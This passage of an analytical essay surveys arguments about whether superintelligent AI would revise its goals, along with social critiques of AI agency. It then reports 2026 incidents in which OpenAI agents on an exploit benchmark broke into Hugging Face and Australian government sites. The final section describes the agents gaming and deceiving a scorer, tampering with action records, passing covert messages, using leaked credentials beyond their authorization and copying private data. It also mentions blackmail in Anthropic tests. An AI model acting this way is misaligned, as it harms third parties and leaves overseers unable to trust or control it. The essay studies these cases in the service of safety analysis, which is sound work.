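Totschnig thinks a superintelligence would choose its own goals, which he calls full autonomy. Philosophers usually mean this by autonomy, whereas engineers call a machine autonomous if it can operate without human guidance. A self-driving car can't question its goal because it knows only about traffic, but a general intelligence would understand what goals are. Totschnig argues that it would know it has reason to pursue a goal only if some value supports that goal, and would abandon a goal without such support. What it chose instead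 would depend on whether it thought values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or its own will. He concludes that we needn't fear a machine that pursues nothing but making paperclips, but can't expect one that stays loyal to us permanently either.

Totschnig's argument assumes that discovering a goal has no justification would motivate the machine to drop it. Hume denied that a belief could do this by itself. A machine could understand that people want their goals to have a justification and still make paperclips without one, as an atheist can understand a religious duty without feeling bound by it.

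### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, also expect a superintelligence to reconsider its goals. They object that the usual argument for catastrophic risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control requires *general* intelligence like ours. Its other premise, the orthogonality thesis, holds only for *instrumental* intelligence. They accept each premise in its own sense, but argue that the two can't be combined because they are about different kinds of intelligence.

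Müller and Cannon think general intelligence includes the ability to step outside a task. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide to lose so that they both enjoy it, or may stop playing to deal with something more important. A chess program that can process only its 64 squares is no threat to anyone. In stories about dangerous chess programs, the program can reason beyond the board, and it works out that it needs electricity and that people might turn it off. Müller and Cannon ask why its reasoning would stop there. It seems arbitrary to them to suppose that a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, could work out that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but not that some goals are better than others.

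They consider two ways of repairing the argument. Perhaps no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to reflect on, or perhaps the machine would see what was right but lack the motivation to do it. They think both are substantial extra assumptions that need defending. But they accept that an AI with only instrumental intelligence could cause enormous damage if people designed or used it badly.

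### Häggström's reply

Häggström argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He starts with Müller and Cannon's four suggested explanations for why a superintelligence might keep a bad goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, or not inclined to. It might reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the new ones.

He argues that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, because it can do any kind of thinking that humans can. He also argues that it would act on its revised goals, because in AI research a system's goals are whatever it acts to achieve. He is unsure how often it would reflect on its final goal. Humans seem to do this more than other animals, so a superintelligence might do it even more, but that could depend on its design.

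Häggström expects that a superintelligence would reflect on its goal and keep it. To decide whether preserving ecosystems is a better goal than making paperclips, a machine needs a criterion. If its current goal is to make paperclips, it will judge both options by how many paperclips they lead to, and will nearly always keep that goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why such an intelligent machine couldn't move beyond this narrow criterion. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal had never really been to maximise paperclips, but to make them until it found something worthier.

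Häggström also argues that the Go machine can consider whether killing all humans has negative utility, which is a thought it supposedly can't have. But it might not conclude that this is true. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means winning fewer games of Go, then killing everyone has none, other things being equal, so the machine is right not to believe that it does. Häggström suspects that humans try out new goals partly because we are confused about what we want. The closest human equivalent he can think of to the machine's single-mindedness is a drug addict who robs his mother to buy heroin.

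Müller and Cannon could insist that "negative utility" should mean something objective, such as an increase in suffering. The machine might then agree that killing everyone has negative utility but reply that it cares only about Go. Häggström thinks it would stop only if three controversial philosophical claims were all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them must act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. If it is true, most of his reply fails. He also admits that his answer to Lindenfors is slightly circular, because it assumes that a final goal can be stable, which was part of their dispute.

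Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but doesn't rule it out, so he treats the possibility as reducing the risk of catastrophe without removing it. For example, if that risk would otherwise be 10%, and there is a 20% chance that the Tall Order is true and would keep us safe, the risk falls to 8%. He also reports Armstrong's suggestion that a machine reflecting on its goals might settle on any of several, fewer than the orthogonality thesis implies but more than the single one that the Tall Order requires. Developers would then have to start the machine with a goal that it would revise into a good one.

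Häggström's reply seems to succeed against Müller and Cannon. They give good reasons to think a superintelligence could ask whether its goal was worth pursuing, but they don't show that it would care about the answer. However, his reply assumes that the machine has a goal clear enough to serve as a criterion. If a system's goals are vague or conflict with one another, reflection could change them a good deal, as Petersen argues.

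### Concern for all sentient beings

Petersen thinks reflection might lead a machine to take everybody's goals into account. He begins with Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines a similar woman, Hortense, who books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified that day and cancel, so she might have to hire thugs to drag her there. Petersen infers that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. Because software can copy and alter itself, a machine will find no sharp line between its future self and a descendant that shares its goal. It will also find none between itself and the designers who gave it the goal, or between them and other people. If it then looks for the goal that fits best with the goals of all creatures, Petersen thinks it is reasoning ethically.

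Petersen's argument requires that the machine's goal be complex enough to need learning, that the machine learn it by seeking coherence, and that the search extend to its successors, its designers and finally everyone else. The last extension seems weakest. Everest is clearly a mountain even though no sharp line separates hills from mountains. Similarly, a machine could recognise that other creatures' goals shade into its own and still give them almost no weight, because coherence alone doesn't determine the weights. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's view that a perfectly coherent Caligula could want as much suffering as possible. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. That is not low for such a long argument, since six independent claims would each have to be about 82% likely to have a 30% chance of all being true.

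A machine could also come to care about all sentient beings if Häggström's Tall Order were true and the correct morality gave weight to every creature that can suffer. The weakest premise is that knowing the moral truth would compel the machine to act on it. The result might also be bad for us. Häggström recalls an argument from Bostrom's 2014 book that if pleasure were the only thing that mattered, a superintelligence would have strong reasons to turn all available matter, including us, into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which we keep the Milky Way and almost everything else becomes hedonium.

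### A benevolent machine that would rather we did not exist

*Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (Metzinger, 2017) presents a thought experiment in which an altruistic superintelligence that respects human values concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future conscious beings on Earth. Anti-natalism is the view that coming into existence is bad, and its supporters generally want people to stop having children, not to kill anyone. *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment* (Gloor) describes the machine as built to help us with ethical deliberation.

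The machine discovers that conscious creatures suffer far more than they realise. Evolution has given them an "existence bias" that makes them do almost anything to stay alive, whether or not their lives are good. The machine also notices that people think helping someone who is suffering is more urgent than making a happy person happier, and infers that we value reducing suffering above increasing joy. Nobody can suffer from not existing, so it decides that it would be kindest for conscious life on Earth to end.

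Metzinger assigns no probability to this, and he doesn't assume that there are any moral facts. The machine could keep its final goal of serving us and change only its beliefs about what would serve us, so goal-content integrity wouldn't prevent this result, even if developers had made the machine permanently benevolent.

The argument depends on four premises: the machine reasons about our values better than we do, most lives contain more suffering than we think, reducing suffering takes priority over increasing happiness, and our wish to keep living is a bias that the machine may discount. Metzinger says the second premise might be false. He adds that new technology, perhaps developed with the machine's help, might make human lives better, though wild animals would still suffer.

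But the premise about bias looks weaker. Suppose a life contains 60 units of happiness and 40 of suffering. Its overall value is 20 if they count equally and −20 if suffering counts double. The machine could not learn which weighting to use by measuring the life more accurately, so it has to consult our values, and the desire to live is among the strongest of them. Metzinger dismisses that desire because it evolved without regard for our interests, but our aversion to pain also evolved, and the machine takes that seriously.

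### Deference to other superintelligences

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) discusses a motive that would come from outside both the machine and humanity. The "cosmic host" is the being or group of beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of superintelligences in distant galaxies, the people running a simulation we live in, or a god. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, partly because an infinite universe would contain infinitely many advanced civilisations. Its members might have developed shared norms, as countries did with the Geneva Conventions.

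The host might also influence places it can't reach. Suppose a distant superintelligence can predict how a paperclip machine on Earth will behave, and makes paperclips only if it predicts that the machine will follow the host's norms. If the machine knew this, it would have a reason to follow them, even though the two could never communicate.

Bostrom mainly argues that we have reason to make any superintelligence we build a good "cosmic citizen", partly out of prudence and partly out of something like good manners. Similarly, if you share a sleeping compartment on a train with people who all want the window open, you may have a moral reason to leave it open even if you want it closed and are strong enough to close it. Bostrom doesn't argue that a machine would reach this conclusion by itself.

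For a machine to defer to a host's norms, the host must exist, its members must share norms, the machine must be able to learn them, and following them must serve something it already cares about. A machine with no moral concern would defer only while doing so served its goals. Bostrom notes that some prudential reasons to comply depend on uncertainty that a better-informed agent might not have. The machine would also not need to change its final goal. In a 2012 footnote, Bostrom considered an agent that treats its own choices as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will do. It might adopt a goal of helping them because this would be evidence that they had adopted the same goal towards it, but he pointed out that it could get an equivalent result by acting as if it had that goal.

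The weakest premise is that the machine could find out what the norms are. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that the host will reward it for sparing humanity and a 1% chance of an equal reward for doing the opposite. These cancel out, so it needs some reason to think one norm is more likely than the other. Bostrom offers a few hints. Advanced societies might converge on similar values, and even rivals might favour a rule that would end their fighting. He also mentions that almost all misaligned AIs, across many civilisations, might be misaligned in the same direction. If so, the host's norms might reflect what those AIs want, and a machine that deferred to those norms could act against human interests.

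## The argument that AI's apparent will is a social product

Some critics argue that when an AI seems to want something, the wanting comes mainly from the companies, markets and workers that produced it, and people wrongly credit it to the machine. They think everyone in the debate about reflection is mistaken to treat the goal as the machine's own, whether the machine keeps it, revises it or defers to a cosmic host. Their argument is about where the behaviour comes from, so it doesn't depend on Searle's view that a computer without consciousness can have no motives.

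### How a company's aim comes to look like a machine's

A hypothetical company sells a chatbot as a companion. Its investors expect fast growth, and a rival will take its users if it falls behind. Its managers need a target they can measure, so they choose how long people keep talking. Low-paid workers rate sample replies and tend to prefer the warm ones. The underlying network has already learned from novels and letters what lonely people say when someone is about to leave.

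Suppose users type "goodnight" to a chatbot. When it just says goodnight back, 2 in 100 keep talking. When it says that it will be lonely, 10 in 100 do. Training rewards longer conversations, so it makes the plea more common, and users conclude that the chatbot hates being alone.

Nobody at the company asked for a lonely chatbot. Investment and competition gave the company a reason to prolong conversations, so its managers created a score that rewarded longer ones. The chatbot learned what to say from other people's writing and ratings. The user can't see any of this and assumes that the desire belongs to the chatbot, because it is the only other party to the conversation.

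The earlier account of training covered what a network would learn from a given reward. The critics also ask why a company would choose that reward and why people see the trained network as a mind.

### A will without a willer

Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer, who have experience in linguistics, cognitive science and machine learning, begin *Why We Fear AI* (2025) with the cynical explanation that fear of AI is marketing. On this account, saying that a product might destroy humanity makes it sound powerful, and makes complaints about energy use or discrimination look small by comparison. They think this is partly true but doesn't explain why people with nothing to sell are also afraid.

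Blix and Glimmer's own explanation, in the chapter *Capital, Will, and Artificial Intelligence*, starts with the sorcerer's apprentice, who brings brooms to life to carry water, can't stop them and causes a flood. We seem equally unable to stop our oil wells, although an oil well, unlike a broom in the story, works only because people operate it. The operators don't decide how much oil to pump. Company boards do, but board members aren't really free to choose less. A chief executive who makes less profit than expected soon loses the job, and a company that accepts lower profits loses its market to others. The pursuit of profit continues whoever is in charge, so Blix and Glimmer describe it as a will that is somebody's and nobody's at once. An oil well has to keep extracting oil when somebody owns it as capital, meaning an asset that has to yield more assets.

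People find it hard to think about a will like this. The cultural critic Mark Fisher wrote that global capitalism has no centre, and that this is "radically unthinkable". We keep imagining that somebody is in charge and could act differently, even when we know nobody is.

Blix and Glimmer see a parallel in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about language models by the linguist Emily Bender and three colleagues. To understand what people say, we guess at what they have in mind. If someone at dinner asks whether you can pass the salt, you infer that they want it. We can't help making similar guesses about a chatbot's text, although the paper argues that no author with intentions produced it.

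Blix and Glimmer suspect that people imagine the same mind behind both capital's apparent will and a machine's text, although neither comes from a mind. They argue that the only technology we have seen act autonomously is technology that serves as capital, so when a machine starts to talk, we imagine that it always wants more, as capital seems to.

They read the paperclip story as the sorcerer's apprentice in an industrial setting. In their view, it ought to be about what happens when people use tools to make unlimited profit, but it instead attributes company directors' desire for profit to the machine and treats superintelligence as the problem.

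Blix and Glimmer say that speculation about superintelligent AI is *often* really about capital. Their publisher, Common Notions, goes further on its page for *Why We Fear AI*, saying that the fears "are actually about capitalism". The weaker claim helps explain why so many people who have never read Bostrom find the paperclip machine so compelling, whereas Bostrom explains only why such a machine is possible. It may also explain why the story affects people differently. A chief executive may experience the drive for profit as a personal ambition, while someone in a menial job experiences it as the opposite of freedom.

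The argument is less convincing as an interpretation of the paperclip story. Goethe took the plot of his 1797 poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" from Lucian, a second-century writer, so the idea of a tool that won't stop is much older than oil companies. A company that wants profit also stops making paperclips when nobody will buy them, whereas Bostrom's machine doesn't need customers. It expands because more resources would help it make more paperclips, and a machine built by a charity or a government could expand for the same reason.

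The idea of a will without a willer may even support Bostrom's concern. Competition removes companies that don't pursue profit, so the survivors act as if they wanted profit, whatever their directors want. Training likewise strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, whether or not anybody wanted it. The behavioral selection model predicts a network's motives by the same reasoning. If selection can give an oil company a persistent drive that nobody in it chose, it could presumably give a network one too.

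In *Pre-Digestion of the Status Quo*, a review from the political left, Villarreal (2025) doubts that capital controls capitalists this tightly. He argues that when capitalists don't compete too fiercely, they can collectively decide not to invest, and that they have done so in recent decades while industry decayed. If he is right, the will belongs to people after all. But he accepts that the pressure to cut costs and automate has greatly affected how companies develop and use AI.

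Villarreal also finds the book's explanation of fear too neat. Blix and Glimmer argue that software for monitoring Amazon's warehouse workers reminds people of Skynet, the computer in the Terminator films, more than a shelf-stacking robot does. They say this is because people higher up the hierarchy are terrified of being treated like those at the bottom. Villarreal replies that plenty of people are frightened by robots doing menial work, as the comments under any Boston Dynamics video show. He thinks people fear general abilities that anyone could use for any purpose. His most serious complaint is that the book hardly engages with the arguments for expecting AI to escape human control. Those arguments could be right even if Blix and Glimmer are right about why they frighten people.

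### Chiang's devil and Alexander's reply

Blix and Glimmer quote an interview in which the science fiction writer Ted Chiang said that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism. Chiang had made a narrower argument in his 2017 essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. The essay discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the task of picking strawberries, destroys civilisation and covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang observed that this sounds absurd to most people. He suggested that technologists take it seriously because their own companies behave in a similar way, since every startup would like to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors. He argued that Silicon Valley had imagined superintelligence as "no-holds-barred capitalism".

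Chiang's explanation concerns a particular group of people, whereas Blix and Glimmer's could apply to anyone living under capitalism. They would also disagree about the remedy. Chiang wanted companies to develop "insight", the ability to step back and ask whether what they are doing is a good idea. He didn't want to abandon capitalism completely. Blix and Glimmer would probably reply that a chief executive who acted on such insight at the expense of profit would soon lose their job.

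Chiang considered and rejected the marketing explanation. If big technology companies were using AI as a distraction, he would have expected Mark Zuckerberg to give the loudest warnings, but Zuckerberg was fairly complacent about AI. Chiang thought the fears were probably genuine but didn't reflect a real threat. By 2023, he was closer to Blix and Glimmer. In a *New Yorker* essay that year, quoted in idiolect's *Capitalism is the machine* (2024), he called AI dangerous to the extent that it increases the power of capitalism. He feared that corporations would use AI to destroy the environment and the working class for the sake of shareholders.

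The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to the 2017 essay in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He accepted that corporations and superintelligences are alike, since both are non-human optimisers that could know people have complex values without caring. But he didn't see how this resemblance showed that the fear of AI is mistaken. He argued that stars resemble fusion power plants, yet nobody concludes from this that we will never build a fusion power plant.

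Alexander was also wary of the claim that technologists were projecting their own faults onto machines. He described amateur therapists who meet a patient worried that her husband hates their children. They decide that she unconsciously hates the children herself, and are shocked to learn that he is abusing them. Alexander also argued that anyone can invent such an explanation for anything, and jokingly suggested that physicists believe in black holes because star physicists suck up money that should go to the humanities.

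He also pointed out that the worry started outside Silicon Valley, with Bostrom in Oxford and Yudkowsky, who he thought was living in Chicago at the time. The technology industry took it up later. So projection can't explain where the idea came from, though it could still help explain why technologists found it persuasive.

Alexander's reply seems right about the logic, and his example of Facebook weakens another part of Chiang's argument. Chiang found it odd that an AI could solve problems that no human could and yet never ask whether its plan was a good idea. Facebook's employees know that people value time with friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. If an organisation can cause harm that its own people understand, understanding alone won't stop a machine from causing harm either.

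Some of Alexander's readers objected that Chiang's real subject was capitalism, so he didn't need to show that AI is safe. Most of the essay is about capitalism, but Chiang also dismisses the threat from AI. He says superintelligence is so poorly defined that we could equally well imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that does nothing except prove theorems. One reader replied that if a superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, only a lack of imagination would make us think most of them were safe. Like Bostrom's claim that most possible goals are ruinous, this reply doesn't help much in predicting which form developers will produce.

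### Large models as cultural technology

Other critics focus less on capitalism than on what a language model is. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that it is a basic mistake to think of large models as intelligent agents, and that we should compare them with writing, markets and bureaucracies.

Farrell and colleagues compare a language model to a market price. A price condenses the circumstances of countless buyers and sellers into a number, losing a great deal of information but letting people use the result without knowing the details. They think a language model does something similar with human writing, and also lets people rearrange it, for example by turning a plain argument into flowery metaphors. The model depends on people in other ways too, including tens of thousands of workers who rate its answers. Someone who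 asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through the machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and the people who rated the results.

Farrell and colleagues suggest that people see AI as an agent because they find it hard to think about large systems and easy to think about characters. They call chatbots the successors to Hercules and Peter Rabbit, because storytellers have always used invented characters to pass on information. People also talk about markets and states as if they were agents.

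This argument explains the humanlike behaviour of today's models much better than Bostrom's account does, since his list of ways to predict an AI's motives did not include human writing. It also gives a reason to expect these models to be least reliable in situations that rarely appear in their training data. The models could still do harm under this argument. Farrell and colleagues recall that central banks reduced the economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, which helped cause the 2008 financial crisis.

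But their description fits a network trained only to predict text better than it fits one that developers have also trained by reward to complete long tasks. They treat human ratings as another source of human knowledge, not as something that might give the model a goal. Whether the late version of o3 described earlier kept its promise depended largely on what it had read about its grader. A library catalogue, which is one of Farrell and colleagues' comparisons, does not adjust to information about what librarians prefer.

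Farrell and colleagues contrast large models with humans and other animals, which act on a changing world, revise their picture of it and invent new goals. They see no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't do the same one day, but they don't think making large models larger will achieve it. Bostrom was writing about future machines, so they contradict him less than it first appears. They disagree more clearly with people who expect today's methods to produce such a machine soon. They also think this expectation distracts us from existing problems, but that is an argument about priorities and could be correct even if the expectation is too.

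### Agency as something people grant

In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that something is an agent only when other people treat it as one. They deny that agency is a property of a machine, and argue that it makes no sense to say AI models are becoming "more agentic" in the way they might become faster.

They divide agency into flexibility and accountability. A bus driver's flexibility, for example, consists of controlling the bus, planning how to keep to the timetable and being able to foresee that the passengers will complain if it is late. The driver is accountable because the passengers can praise or blame the driving, and because the driver has rights, such as refusing to let someone on, and duties, such as stopping at red lights.

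Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions of an agent from 1990s AI research against a list of features. All six definitions included controlling and planning one's behaviour, and five included nothing else on the list. The sixth, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, also required an agent to anticipate others and have obligations to them. Timaite and Castelle conclude that AI researchers have mostly used "agent" for things that nobody can hold to account.

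This could be convenient for companies. If a firm's AI agent deletes a customer's records, saying "the agent decided to delete them" draws attention away from the firm's choice to let an unreliable program do so. The word "rogue" can have the same effect. Timaite and Castelle warn of "agency washing", in which companies avoid liability by blaming their products. They would like regulators to license AI agents for limited purposes, much as California has granted and withdrawn permission for self-driving cars. They also suggest testing whether we really regard an AI as an agent by asking if we would give it a present and expect one in return.

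Timaite and Castelle are clearly more useful than Bostrom on who should answer for what a machine does, a subject he says very little about. A company that chose the task, the reward and the permissions shouldn't escape blame because its product also did some planning. But Timaite and Castelle don't explain what the product will do. A machine could still be excellent at planning even if nobody regarded it as an agent.

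Timaite and Castelle also criticise experiments on deception by AI models. In one, researchers told a model that it wanted to achieve something and put it in a situation where it would have to deceive someone to do so. Timaite and Castelle say that this treats the model as an agent with obligations before the experiment begins, so it is unsurprising that the researchers then find one. The criticism is fair for any study that concludes from such a prompt that the model has a desire of its own, but it doesn't explain differences between the conditions of a single experiment. In Anthropic's blackmail tests, the researchers presumably thought of the models in the same way throughout, yet the blackmail almost disappeared when nothing threatened the model or its goal. Something in the model, whatever we call it, responded to that change.

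### Who benefits from talk of superintelligence

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that talking about superintelligence at all gives power to the people who build AI. By warning of a catastrophe that only they understand, they become humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires huge investment and little regulation.

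O'Sullivan describes the people who lose out. Software calculates the routes that Amazon's warehouse workers follow and monitors their bathroom breaks. Content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, look at images of abuse all day so that AI systems can learn to filter them, and many suffer psychological harm. He thinks governments neglect these people because governments are preparing for more powerful systems that don't exist yet. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, mentioned labour and civil rights, but its strongest requirements applied to the largest models.

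O'Sullivan's other main complaint is about the claim that AI progress is inevitable. Researchers have been predicting human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since at least the mid-twentieth century. He says this forecast is close enough to justify enormous investment but distant enough to put off any reckoning. He thinks executives who say that nobody can stop progress mean that nobody can stop them.

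O'Sullivan therefore disagrees with Blix and Glimmer about who is responsible. They say that executives can't choose otherwise because the market would replace them, while he insists that specific people's choices determine how technology develops. If Blix and Glimmer are right, people could use the idea of a will without a willer as an excuse, much like "the agent did it". But O'Sullivan's own account includes the pressure they describe, since each company in it says it has to hurry in case a less careful competitor gets there first.

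O'Sullivan's main example is OpenAI's attempt to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board had concerns about Altman's honesty. Many employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and anyone who went with him. He soon returned, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. O'Sullivan concludes that the rhetoric about protecting humanity gives way when it conflicts with profit.

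This account explains the politics of AI far better than Bostrom's arguments, which can't explain why a government regulates hypothetical machines before warehouse software, or why investors value a company more highly when it claims to be building humanity's last invention. But people can benefit from a claim whether or not it is true. A firm that sells burglar alarms has a reason to exaggerate the risk of burglary, and the way to find out the real risk is to look at crime figures.

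O'Sullivan concedes some of this. He credits Bostrom with organising incoherent fears into a rigorous framework, and says that the ideas become distorted mainly when companies and politicians take them up. He also complains that the theory developed in isolation from real AI systems. That was a reasonable objection to Bostrom's 2014 book, but researchers have since tested parts of the theory on trained models. The OpenAI example does little to reassure anyone who fears superintelligence, because if commercial pressure can overcome a board whose job is to restrain a company, it could also lead that company to release a dangerous machine.

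### Corporations as superintelligences

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he told an audience in November 2025 that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures all have abilities that individual humans lack. He sees AI as another way of mapping and extending relationships between people.

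Weyl worries that engineers design AI systems to work separately from people. He says this makes the systems less useful, and also dangerous, because they don't get the feedback they need to stay stable. He contrasts them with Japan's *kaizen* system of factory management. After the Second World War, companies gave workers carefully chosen information about the whole production process, which helped them improve their own part of it. He thinks the ability to monitor oneself and respond to new information matters more for intelligence than doing a task as a human would.

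Bostrom found corporations too loosely integrated to count as superintelligences, and he noted in 2003 that they are much worse than a single person at many things. A large company may be able to design an aircraft, but it can't follow a joke or change its mind halfway through a sentence. This dispute is partly about how to define superintelligence, and Weyl is free to choose his own definition. The more important question is how much our experience of corporations can teach us about superintelligent machines.

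We can learn things from corporations that we can't learn from Bostrom's thought experiments. A corporation can pursue a goal for decades although few of its members care about that goal for its own sake, and people can partly control it through laws, competition and strikes. Blix and Glimmer mention the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI to replace them.

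These controls depend on a corporation being made of people. Its employees can refuse an order or talk to a journalist, and it can't work much faster than they do. A company that destroyed humanity would lose its workers and its customers. None of this has to be true of a machine. Artificial minds would also be easy to copy, and a company run by a thousand copies of one AI might be far better integrated than any human organisation, with no member inclined to object. Weyl might reply that this is why AI systems should include people. That is sensible advice about what to build, but competition might still push companies towards systems that can do without people.

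Feedback also has to include the right information. Oil companies get constant feedback from their customers, but Farrell and colleagues note that market prices may leave out the harm from carbon emissions. An AI that monitored its users' satisfaction could likewise remain stable while harming people who don't use it.

### Where a motive came from and what it does now

Suppose the company with the lonely chatbot goes bankrupt and a charity takes the chatbot over. The charity has no investors and doesn't want to keep users up at night. If it leaves the network unchanged, the chatbot will still beg people to stay. The old company's need for growth explains how the chatbot acquired this habit, but to predict what it will say now, we have to know about the network. Similarly, evolution explains why people like sugar, but the people themselves are the ones who like it and eat it.

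The critics could answer that the charity can easily solve its own problem by retraining the chatbot, but other companies under the same commercial pressure will keep producing lonely chatbots. This is the best reason to accept a social explanation alongside a psychological one. Someone who looked only at the network might correct one model after another without asking why they all turned out lonely.

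The social explanation works less well when a model's behaviour doesn't serve the people who made it. A company benefits if its chatbot keeps users talking, so that behaviour reflects the company's aim. But the company doesn't benefit if its programming assistant cheats on tests and delivers software that doesn't work. Commercial pressure may explain why the company used tests that were easy to cheat, but nobody intended the assistant to cheat, so we have to study the assistant itself to find out how far it will take the cheating.

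The two kinds of explanation can also point to the same danger. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk*, a forum post about an article in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, argues that unplugging a dangerous AI might be harder than unplugging the New York Stock Exchange, because an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably also be the most valuable thing in existence. Its owners would have reasons to keep it running, whatever the AI itself wanted.

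In his 2003 paper, Bostrom warns that developers might create the paperclip machine by accident, but also that they might deliberately build a superintelligence to serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it. The deliberate machine would fit the critics' account well, since its goal would come from its owners. It would also fit Bostrom's, because a machine that could outwit everyone else would be just as hard to stop as the paperclip machine.

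## The 2026 agent break-ins explained two ways

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In September, Australia's prime minister revealed that OpenAI agents had also breached several government websites, including one for Medicare, the national health insurance system. We can explain these events by what the agents were trying to achieve, or by what people at OpenAI had built, rewarded and overlooked.

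### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a piece of data called the "flag". The instructions told the agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other method would fail. OpenAI had also tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another.

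On some tasks, the specified weakness can't produce the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a service meant for installing software. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks mentioned in these messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be mentioned as a solved one.

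Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

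Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing the test, and concluded that a scorer would check their records and reject flags produced this way. They therefore organised large projects to fool the scorer, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online. By the next day, agents had used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run their own commands on its servers. They then copied private data.

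The agents had misunderstood the test. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed days earlier by submitting what they already had.

### What counts as evidence of an agent's motive

METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and less to steal solutions. It bases this partly on the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI model sorted their reasons, and most agents had several.

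| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The top two rows are too close to support a firm conclusion. When the sorting model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30%. METR says these motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want to read other attempts to learn about the scorer. OpenAI emphasizes solutions more, calling the agents' attempts to look them up online a primary driver of the incident.

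The sorting is also open to doubt, because the researchers didn't have time to check it in detail. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, for their analysis, and noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. METR saw no sign that it lied, but couldn't rule that out. Even a perfect summary would describe only what the agents wrote, and their actual reasons for acting may have been different.

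The agents' actions are better evidence. They kept working for days to make it look as if they had got the flag properly. An agent that wanted only the flag would have had no reason to continue once it could produce one, and an agent that wanted to do the task as instructed would have reported that it was impossible. At least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in tampering with the record of their actions, but they showed little interest in hiding their reasoning, which they seemed to assume the scorer wouldn't read. They also rarely wrote about deceiving people. We would expect the score-seeking programming assistant in the earlier example to behave this way.

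Some of the agents' behavior doesn't fit a desire to raise their own scores. Agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts but might give the others useful information. Many believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. One that still had a very large budget hesitated, then agreed after others pressed it, reasoning that its "own utility" was perhaps "already near zero". But METR also found that agents freely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and it didn't notice any agents leaving the work to others. OpenAI thinks this cooperation carried over from training that taught agents to work together. The agents' interest in credentials and infrastructure is easier to explain, because these would help with almost any goal.

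The agents also knew that they were going beyond their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found many remarks like this and no case in which an agent decided that attacking Hugging Face was part of the test. This counts against an early Fortune (2026) account suggesting that the models might not have considered their actions cheating. A few agents refused to take part. METR's search of the full set of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

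The best test of the agents' motive would be to tell the same model that the scorer ignores how it gets the flag, and see whether it still attacks anyone. Højmark and colleagues took this approach in their work on beliefs about graders. METR couldn't try it on the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. The claim that the agents wanted to pass therefore rests on what they wrote and on a pattern of behaviour that few other goals would explain.

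### What people at OpenAI did

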